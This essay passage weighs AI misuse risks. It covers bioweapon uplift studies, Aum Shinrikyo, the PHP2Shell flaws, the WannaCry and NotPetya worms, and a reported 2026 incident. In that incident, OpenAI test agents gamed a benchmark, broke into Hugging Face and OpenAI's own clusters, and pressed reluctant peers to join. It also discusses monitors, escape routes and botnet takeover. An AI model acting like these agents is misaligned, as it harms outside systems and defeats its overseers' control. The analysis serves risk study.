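Governments could also limit access to the biological data that are easiest to misuse. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a proposal for tiered access that would reserve such data for legitimate scientists, though it might slow research. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialized biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards, so most developers in this part of the field are not holding back.

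Bostrom thinks that a general ability to survive "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would require extremely effective policing, including worldwide surveillance. He accepts that narrower measures could partly protect against some of them. Buterin prefers protecting potential victims to hunting down every attacker, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it for attack. The two positions overlap, since Bostrom counts a vulnerability as closed once people can affordably prevent the unacceptable damage.

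Buterin adds that defenses don't have to be perfect to deter an attack. An AI that already holds a strong position could lose it if an attack even partly failed, so a likely partial failure may be enough to deter it. This argument is plausible for a system that wants to survive and keep its power, but the risk of failure would not deter people who want mass death and don't care what happens to themselves. Buterin's defenses also depend on the AI not already controlling, hacking or persuading the people who run them.

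### A cult with money and scientists

The danger of a single release would matter little if hardly anyone could make such a weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons program of any known private group. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the apocalypse. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological program had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

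In 1990, cult members drove trucks past two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin. In 1993 they tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo. Neither effort appears to have harmed anyone. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium, and would probably have failed at a later step if it had.

Much of what is known about the program comes from interviews with former members, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report by Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said the program failed because growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Aum's chemists did succeed in making the nerve agent sarin, which members released on the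 Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

Aum's failure is some evidence that biological weapons are harder to make than people often suppose, but Aum was only one group, and often an inept one. Bleek warns that others may make fewer mistakes. The agents Aum tried, anthrax and botulinum toxin, barely spread from person to person, so even a successful attack would not have started an epidemic. The case also supports Bostrom's assumption about motives, since a wealthy organization with scientists among its members wanted to kill on a vast scale.

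The authorities also missed a chance to intervene. In 1993, people who lived near one of the cult's buildings complained about a foul smell, and police collected samples. Nobody tested them until after the subway attack, almost two years later.

### How much AI helps

An AI adviser can correct factual mistakes, but it is harder to see how it would give someone a feel for laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models with their safety filters switched off.

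Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

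AI helped much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets where the two groups could be compared. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

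The two studies are consistent if AI helps mainly with knowledge and planning, while practical skill remains a barrier. Chan and colleagues reach this conclusion in their review, though they also cite an analysis arguing that this barrier is exaggerated. They found no published case of researchers using AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and showing that it worked. Researchers have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, a much smaller step but one that few people would have expected five years earlier.

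Both studies tested models from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the results are better evidence of the least that AI can do for a novice than of the most. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent test, which compared an early version of the company's model Beam with a rival's model, Kimi K3, to see which gave a novice more help in planning a biological attack. The test does little to settle how much AI can help a novice, because it was small, covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant.

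Reflection's choice of comparison could allow the help available to an attacker to grow a great deal, even if each release adds only a little. A developer can truthfully report that its model adds little to what a rival's model already offers, and the next developer can then compare its own model with the first developer's.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that leading developers and government AI institutes treat a major AI-enabled biological attack as a credible concern. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks attacks probably won't happen as soon as they become widely possible, but that he sees a serious risk, over several years, of an attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". The trials so far make it plausible that one unrestricted system could contribute to such an attack, but they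 don't show that it probably would, because they provide little evidence about how many people would try or how often they would succeed.

### Extinction and loss of control

A disease that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a catastrophe whether or not humanity recovered, so the weakest-link view can be right even if the disease would not cause extinction. Extinction is a much higher bar, and Bostrom treats it as part of a separate, stronger hypothesis about existential risk.

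If a disease killed 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people, 82 million would survive. If it killed 99.9%, 8.2 million would survive, which Buterin says is about as many people as lived on Earth while humans were evolving. To kill everyone, a pathogen would have to reach remote islands, ships and isolated villages, and kill even the people with the most natural resistance. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, and Europe's states and churches survived it. But medieval villages grew their own food. Survivors of a modern pandemic might lose electricity, medicine and food supplies at once, and small scattered groups might never rebuild.

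In the scenario that Buterin criticizes, an AI releases a dozen pathogens that spread silently, then sends drones to kill the survivors. An AI able to do that would already have factories, robots and considerable freedom to act, so people would have lost most of their control over it before the release.

A pandemic would not by itself put an AI in charge. A terrorist could use an AI system with no aims of its own to start one, and millions might die without any AI gaining power. A misaligned system that did seek power might use an epidemic, or the threat of one, to weaken or blackmail the people who could stop it. But until robots can run power stations and chip factories, a disease that kills the workers would also threaten the AI.

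## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and earlier computer worms

Defenders can remove a weakness from software, which they can't do with the human body. Once programmers fix a flaw, attacks that depend on it fail on every computer with the fix. Software should therefore suit the containment view better than biology does, as long as defenders find the flaws first and people install the fixes.

In October 2026 neither condition fully held for PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on some web servers without logging in. The first occurred when a request reached its memory limit at a particular moment, after which PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. The second let a request use memory that belonged to an earlier request.

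### Ten weeks to write a fix

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first signs of the memory problem to 2024, when a developer noticed them while fixing something else. Nobody knew how to turn the problem into an attack. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this delay a "structural failure".

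It was uncertain whether an attack was possible until researchers used AI to find one. The security company Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, under a program run by OpenAI, and on August 11 it reported a way to take over servers. Calif worked with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). OpenAI also reported the underlying flaw on August 11, and on August 24 the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it.

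The repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The maintainers kept it secret while they prepared the largest hosting companies, so that much of the web would be safe before attackers learned what to look for. The secrecy lasted until the afternoon of October 20, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' catalog numbers began to circulate online. Calif then published a video of its own attack by mistake. The next morning, the software company Chainguard published software that already contained the fix, which attackers could compare with the old code for clues to the flaws.

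PHP released the fixes on October 21, a day ahead of schedule (PHP Architect, *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22*, 2026) and 71 days after Calif's report. Organizations including the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and several European governments restricted access to their sites or took servers offline. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

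Amazon runs decoy servers to attract and record attacks, and one of them received a PHP2Shell attempt on October 17, before the leak, according to a company report quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Amazon could not tell how the attacker knew about the flaw. It also found demonstration attacks from about 2 a.m. UTC on October 21, some 11 hours after the leak began and 12 hours before the official fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass attempts followed soon after the fix was released.

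### Why so few attacks worked

By October 26, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation and no public report of a successful attack on a real organization. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the statement because it could not confirm the link. The clearest successes were 35 break-ins on a decoy that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had set up to be easy to attack.

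GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts against the company's decoys up to October 28, of which two succeeded, or about one in 100,000. That rate is a poor guide to real websites, which differ from decoys and from one another, but the count shows how often people tried with tools that didn't work.

There were some victims. Tsai quotes a November report by the security company Dream, whose researchers found traces of an apparently Chinese campaign that used AI and took full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment with ties to the US government. This is a serious crime, but 25 servers is a very small number compared with the millions of websites that run PHP.

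Part of the explanation is that the attack has to reach the right slot in the server's memory, which is feasible on a quiet test machine but hard on a busy server, where each new visitor changes the order of the slots. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits both luck and the secrecy that allowed large hosts to prepare. Better attackers could have overcome the technical obstacle. The head of the security company Trail of Bits said it had built an attack that worked on ordinary servers under load, and the company did not release it. If a criminal group had built it first, the damage in October would probably have been much worse.

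Another critical flaw became public two days after the first fixes and was still unpatched on the morning of November 19 (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Later that day, PHP fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Users of PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix (Censys, *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*).

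By December some people thought the industry had overreacted. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the episode was a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The small number of known victims supports the latter. But a reliable attack existed, nobody could be sure on October 21 who had it, and closing a website for a few hours as a precaution did little harm.

The episode gives the containment view only limited support, because defenders seem to have built the first working attack. They then needed ten weeks to write and distribute a fix. If an unrestricted AI had found the same flaw in July and its operator had used it at once, the maintainers would have had to choose between a hasty repair and a long shutdown of many sites during the attacks.

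### Two worms that spread worldwide

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Two worms from 2017 show what can happen when attackers do have a reliable tool, even if a fix already exists.

The WannaCry worm appeared on May 12, 2017, and within days had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. England's health service had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The worm used a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for its own use, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack code in April. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the worm. Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion.

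Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of WannaCry's spread on the first day. Each copy of the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer. Hutchins registered the address for about $11, without knowing at first what this would do. Protection followed the best-shot rule, since one person's success protected computers everywhere, but that success depended on a mistake by the worm's makers.

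NotPetya followed on June 27. Hackers from Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there into the worldwide networks of companies that did business in Ukraine. It reportedly brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. The worm looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

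NotPetya spread mainly inside connected company networks and did not search the whole internet for victims, so it ran out of new computers to reach even though nobody found a switch to turn it off. It also disabled the machines it infected, which then could not pass it on. Some companies saved part of their networks by unplugging cables.

Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw on March 14, 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Britain's National Audit Office found that the infected health organizations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. A hospital can't easily switch off a scanner to update it, and the update may stop the scanner's own software from working. Microsoft had also ended free support for Windows XP years before, and released a free patch for it only after WannaCry began to spread.

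The NotPetya worm could infect even patched computers. It collected passwords from the memory of each machine it infected and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole company. The weakest-link rule therefore applied within networks but not to the world as a whole, since companies without a connection to an infected network were mostly unharmed.

NotPetya's ten billion dollars in damage was about 0.01% of the world's economic output in 2017. Bostrom's definition of devastation requires losing more than half of world output for over a decade, and half of one year's output is about 4,000 times the damage from NotPetya. Most of the harm from NotPetya was also reversible, since companies could reinstall their software and hospitals could rebook appointments.

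So one release can do billions of dollars of harm and still fall far short of catastrophe. But the two worms don't set an upper limit on the harm, because both relied on methods their makers had chosen in advance. A capable AI system could look for new flaws as defenders closed the old ones, and would be less likely to leave in a kill switch that anyone could use for $11. It could also attack power or water supplies, where repairs take longer and failures kill people. Lohn says that cyberattacks are usually less disastrous in themselves than nuclear war or a new pathogen, but can in principle lead to disasters in almost every other field.

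### A hundred flaws

If AI makes flaws easier for everyone to find, the attacker may gain at first and the defender later, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software. They call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. Land warfare is another example. When both armies are small, the defender can't cover a long border, so the attacker finds a gap. If both armies grow a hundredfold, the defender can post troops along the whole border.

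Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some at random. If each finds 50, the defender misses an average of 25 of the flaws the attacker found, the highest average possible when both find equally many. If each finds 80, the attacker can use only 16 on average.

This assumes that everyone installs every patch. Suppose instead that patches reach only a share *p* of servers. If each side finds *x* of the 100 flaws, the average number that the attacker can use on a randomly chosen server is

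*x* × (1 − *p* × *x* / 100).

| Flaws that each side finds | All servers patched | 70% patched | 50% patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 33 | 38 |
| 80 | 16 | 35 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 50 |

If every server is patched, the attacker's position worsens once both sides have found more than half of the flaws. If 70% of servers are patched, it starts to worsen only at about 71 flaws, and then only slightly. If 50% or fewer are patched, it never worsens, and better tools for finding flaws always help the attacker. Defenders may therefore gain more from patching faster than from searching better.

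The average number of usable flaws also doesn't show how much a single remaining flaw matters. Suppose each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws and everyone installs the patches. The attacker can then use just one flaw on average. There is a 1% chance that both sides missed the same flaw, which leaves the attacker nothing to use, and a 99% chance that one usable flaw remains. If one flaw is enough to take over a server, the defenders have gained very little until they find the last one, but they have gained a great deal if an attack needs several flaws in a row, as many attacks on well-guarded networks do.

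In real searches, some flaws are easier to find than others, so attackers and defenders will both tend to find the easy ones first rather than finding flaws at random. If everyone found flaws in exactly the same order, a defender who had found 50 would leave nothing for an attacker who had found 50, and whichever side had found more would win. The reports that Calif and OpenAI made on the same day are weak evidence of such overlap, because Calif was using an OpenAI model and both were looking at the same program at the same time.

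New code also adds new flaws. Suppose programmers add 20 a year, and each year defenders find and fix 90% of the flaws in the code. The original 100 fall to 10 after the first search, but over time the number settles at about 22 before each search and about 2 after it. Heavy investment then brings a large and lasting improvement, but the work never ends. A repair can also fix only part of a flaw, as happened with PHP2Shell.

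### Early access for defenders

If the side that searches first has such an advantage, developers can help defenders by giving them a new model before anyone else. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to release to the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. Through its Project Glasswing program, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 others that build or maintain important software.

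Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. In a test of turning known flaws in the web browser Firefox into working attacks, the model succeeded 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The most useful result for defenders came from Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which released a single new version that fixed 271 flaws the model had found.

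Finding flaws was faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced the program, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found still had no patch. Mozilla could handle hundreds of flaws because it has paid staff, controls its own code and can update most users' browsers automatically, but many other projects have none of these advantages.

PHP was in a much weaker position. The PHP Foundation arranged a scan with Claude Mythos, a very capable model, earlier in 2026, but this did not prevent the emergency. The Foundation credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full impact of the memory problem clear in August and September. The maintainers had already been warned in 2024, but they lacked an agreed repair and enough people who understood that part of the code. Between July 1 and mid-October, the security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that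 were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort these reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

Money and staff can ease this. The Foundation hired two people for security work in the summer of 2026, and it says that without its funding several people could not have worked on the October fix full time. The PHP Foundation (2026), announcing a grant for a new security team, adds that several large PHP projects had already acted on credible reports from the new AI tools. But Whittaker describes open-source projects like PHP as massively underfunded, with more reports to handle and about the same number of contributors. Large companies that depend on the software often pay nothing toward it.

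Critics of Project Glasswing doubted that access to Mythos Preview gave defenders much of a lead. The security company AISLE gave several small, cheap models, some of them open-weight, the pieces of code in which Mythos Preview had found its best-known flaws, and they recognized many of the same flaws. This was easier than searching a whole operating system because someone had already chosen the right few lines, so the result doesn't show that the small models could have replaced Mythos Preview. But it suggests that an attacker who can narrow the search may not need the best model.

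Restricting access is also hard to do perfectly. Within weeks of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. The program favored organizations that Anthropic knew and chose. Small hospitals and town governments, which are often slow to patch, could benefit only indirectly, through safer products from their suppliers. That benefit is still real if the products update automatically.

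### Different attackers and different targets

Lohn concludes that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer to whether AI will help offense or defense. He collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 further claims about the character of cyber conflict. He then lists 44 ways AI might affect them, some favoring attackers and others defenders. The "balance" between offense and defense can also refer to different things, including what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how easily a weak state can threaten a strong one, or how much effort people must make to stay safe. A company could suffer less damage than before and still be worse off because its employees spend more time logging in.

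He includes both the argument that attackers need only one success and the argument that they must get through every defense. These seem to contradict each other, but which one applies depends on the target. An attack that works on one server in a thousand is almost useless against a particular bank. Used against ten million servers, it compromises 10,000 of them, which is a big success for a criminal who doesn't care who the victims are.

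If the tenth developer's AI is misaligned and only needs computers on which to copy itself, it can choose the worst-maintained ones in the world, including those running versions of PHP that nobody will ever fix. It would face more resistance if it had to break into a specific, well-guarded place, such as a power grid's control network, which has layers of defense and people watching. The careful majority can protect their own machines from such copies, but they can't easily clean up everyone else's.

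Defenders also work under constraints that attackers can ignore. Lohn counts defenders' bureaucracy and need for reliability among the attacker's advantages, and both slowed the repair of PHP. An attacker's program can crash nine servers and still succeed on the tenth, but a patch that broke one website in ten would be a disaster. AI could write a patch in minutes, but someone would still have to make sure it was safe to install on most of the web.

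The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks the problem will spread well beyond computers (*AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, 2026). He defines a hack as something that a system allows but its designers neither expected nor wanted, which includes tax loopholes and many tricks in finance and politics. AI systems now find and exploit flaws in code largely on their own, and he expects them to do the same with laws and regulations.

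If he is right, software is the easier case for defenders. The PHP maintainers took ten weeks to produce a fix that owners could then install in minutes. A legislature may take years to close a tax loophole, and the people who profit from it will lobby to keep it open. Even then, a new law does not automatically stop the old behavior. On the other hand, courts can strike down an obvious abuse after the fact and a government can freeze the money, whereas a legal order cannot restore files that a worm has destroyed.

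Schneier worries most about AI systems that hack without being asked. He compares them to Volkswagen's engineers, who knowingly programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests and went undetected for years. An AI told to maximize performance and pass the test might find the same trick without intending to deceive, and its developers might simply be pleased with the result. A developer could then deploy an unrestricted AI by accident, with no suspicious traffic or ransom demand to alert defenders.

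## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task by taking many actions on a computer without waiting for a person, and nobody had told these ones to break in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards and did not know what the agents were doing, so this was an accidental unrestricted deployment.

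The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and partly from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, but the isolation failed.

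Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at July 7 to July 13. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from what they published.

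The agents were trying to cheat. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. They sought power only as a means to pass a test, yet between July 11 and July 13 they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

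### Eight weeks of warning signs

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the incident did not learn how much this mattered |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
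| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Nobody intervened |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of July 13 and removed the agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data were safe |
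| July 19 | Another alert went off at OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | It told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

OpenAI linked its agents to the breach 55 days after agents first reached the internet and nine days after the breach began. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the consequences could be more serious if agents attacked a bank or a hospital.

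Even then, OpenAI learned partly by luck that its agents were responsible. Its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some because its unknown attacker had used them, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

OpenAI had working alarms in June and early July, and people investigated them, but no one both understood what the agents were doing and had the authority to end the tests. A faster alarm would not have helped much on June 27, when staff traced the activity to the right test and let it continue.

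OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face either. Wijk and colleagues found that it slowed from the morning of July 12, when many agents' runs had finished, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. The agents had also found little that would help them fool the scorer. Someone who wanted to damage Hugging Face would have kept the agents running.

From July 13 the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had full control of a cluster of its research computers. By July 23 OpenAI had stopped the work it knew involved that family of models, but on July 29 it found another version still in use. OpenAI wanted to stop its agents and owned the machines they ran on, yet it needed nine days after discovering its role to find every version.

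### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separates real threats from routine noise in the company's security data, and a combination of these signals exposed the attack. The staff closed the flaws, replaced passwords and keys, and rebuilt the affected machines. They also had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

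The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, adds that the attack ran for about four days without a person directing it. Hugging Face lost no user data, but it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover test code from real malware.

This is good evidence for the containment view. Hugging Face, a much smaller company than OpenAI, had no warning and no idea who was attacking, but it limited the damage with the help of AI. By then, though, the agents had already spent a weekend inside its network. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its response in July was slower.

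Hugging Face's defenses also protected only Hugging Face, and the agents carried on at OpenAI for most of another week.

Other developers' safeguards hindered the defense. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands, because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a capable model before they need one, but does not present the episode as an argument against safeguards. Developers could also relax the limits for verified defenders, though they would have to verify them before an emergency.

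### What the missing safeguards would have done

OpenAI already had better protection than it used in July. In many training runs and most of its internal coding work, it had AI monitors read its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out as they work. It had not applied these monitors to the ExploitGym tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports later tests of such safeguards. The monitoring system in use by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI repeated the same kind of test using ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A separate system that has a second model review risky actions would have flagged many of the dangerous steps.

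OpenAI was testing its own safeguards on an attack it already understood. It had also expanded its monitoring since July, so the earlier monitoring might have done worse. An alert on July 10 would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the run, which their colleagues had not done two weeks before.

The benefit of a hundredfold drop depends on the number of agents. If agents act independently and each has a 5% chance of attacking something, a hundredfold drop reduces each agent's chance to 0.05%.

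| Number of agents | Average attackers without the safeguards | Average attackers with them | Chance of at least one attacker with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5 | 99% |

A company that runs 10,000 such agents would still almost certainly have an attacker among them. But five attackers are easier to catch than 500, and they may achieve much less. Wijk and colleagues think the OpenAI agents, as a group, reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

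The agents in July influenced one another's decisions. Of the 533 active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in. One agent had stopped because it judged that it should not harm real infrastructure, but it continued after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and a few interfered with the transfer of private data, but others went ahead. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the agents could also talk one another out of their doubts.

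A developer that applied known safeguards would therefore probably have prevented the attack or cut it short. A reckless developer may apply none, and a criminal who had the model would remove them. OpenAI's results provide little evidence about how to contain a system run by either one, beyond what Hugging Face managed from outside.

OpenAI restricted the models it sold but ran a more dangerous one under weaker limits in its own tests, so it doesn't fit neatly with either the nine careful developers or the careless tenth. The least careful deployment in the world could therefore take place inside a laboratory that is usually careful and may have the most capable model.

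### Breaking in and getting away

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into someone else's computers, breaking out of a restricted environment, full escape, and infiltration by an AI insider. The Hugging Face incident involved the first two. The other two remain hypothetical, although news stories often treat every "rogue AI" incident as an escape.

In July, the agents acted on Hugging Face's computers, but the models behind them ran on OpenAI's, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew. This was not a full escape, in which a system keeps running outside its developer's reach. Sourbut notes that ordinary break-ins already cost the world trillions of dollars a year and that people largely manage them. After a full escape, defenders would have to find every copy of the system, possibly in several countries, while the system looked for new places to run.

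Full escape is harder than a break-in partly because large models are so big. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. Limiting outgoing traffic therefore gives a developer's staff more time to notice a theft. The copy would then need a group of expensive data-center chips to run on. Hijacked home computers don't have these chips, but a cloud company's customers can rent them.

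Agents can also leave things behind without escaping. On July 19, agents powered by a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left on the company's systems and used it to regain administrator access. Programs that a model leaves on other people's computers could likewise keep running after its developer shuts down the model. They would be less dangerous than the model, since an ordinary program can't devise a new attack when defenders block the old one.

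### A botnet or a security failure

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly misaligned as the one in July, could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers that obey a common controller. He wrote this in September 2026, so he meant about March to September 2027. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would keep growing as AI became more powerful, unless developers added the necessary guardrails.

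Damage of $300 billion would be 30 times that of the NotPetya worm, but less than a third of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. It would not in itself be a catastrophe. The botnet's persistence is more worrying than the initial cost, because capable agents running it might infect computers again after their owners clean them.

Botnets can last for years even without AI. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers in 2008 and 2009, and some were still infected many years later. A coalition of companies limited the damage by registering domain names that the worm would contact for orders. Conficker's makers had to write each new version themselves, but a group of AI agents could change its own methods in response to such a defense.

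Taking over the internet would still be much harder than entering one company. Phones, home routers and bank computers run different software, so the agents would have to exploit many flaws faster than people could fix them. They would also have to do this before their developer shut them down, or else escape its control fully. In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to recognize that the agents were its own. That delay is a concern because NotPetya did most of its damage within hours.

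Amodei offers no calculation for his estimate of 6 to 12 months, and one incident is little to base a date on. His argument that the danger is growing is stronger, because abilities can improve while misalignment stays the same, and he acknowledges less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic, the company he heads. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) notes that Anthropic's agents left a test environment and hacked three organizations.

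In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) see the July attack mainly as a security failure. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it, and that OpenAI did not use them. They do not think a rogue agent is automatically catastrophic, and they say defenders should identify the particular harms agents could cause, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, and prepare for each.

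They also find some reassurance in how early the problem appeared. When the world learned about the agents, they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reaction was fierce. If AI improves gradually, companies and governments should get more such warnings before a severe incident.

Other incidents weaken this argument because people learned about them late. An OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. Both incidents did little harm, but they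 could do little to warn people who didn't know about them.

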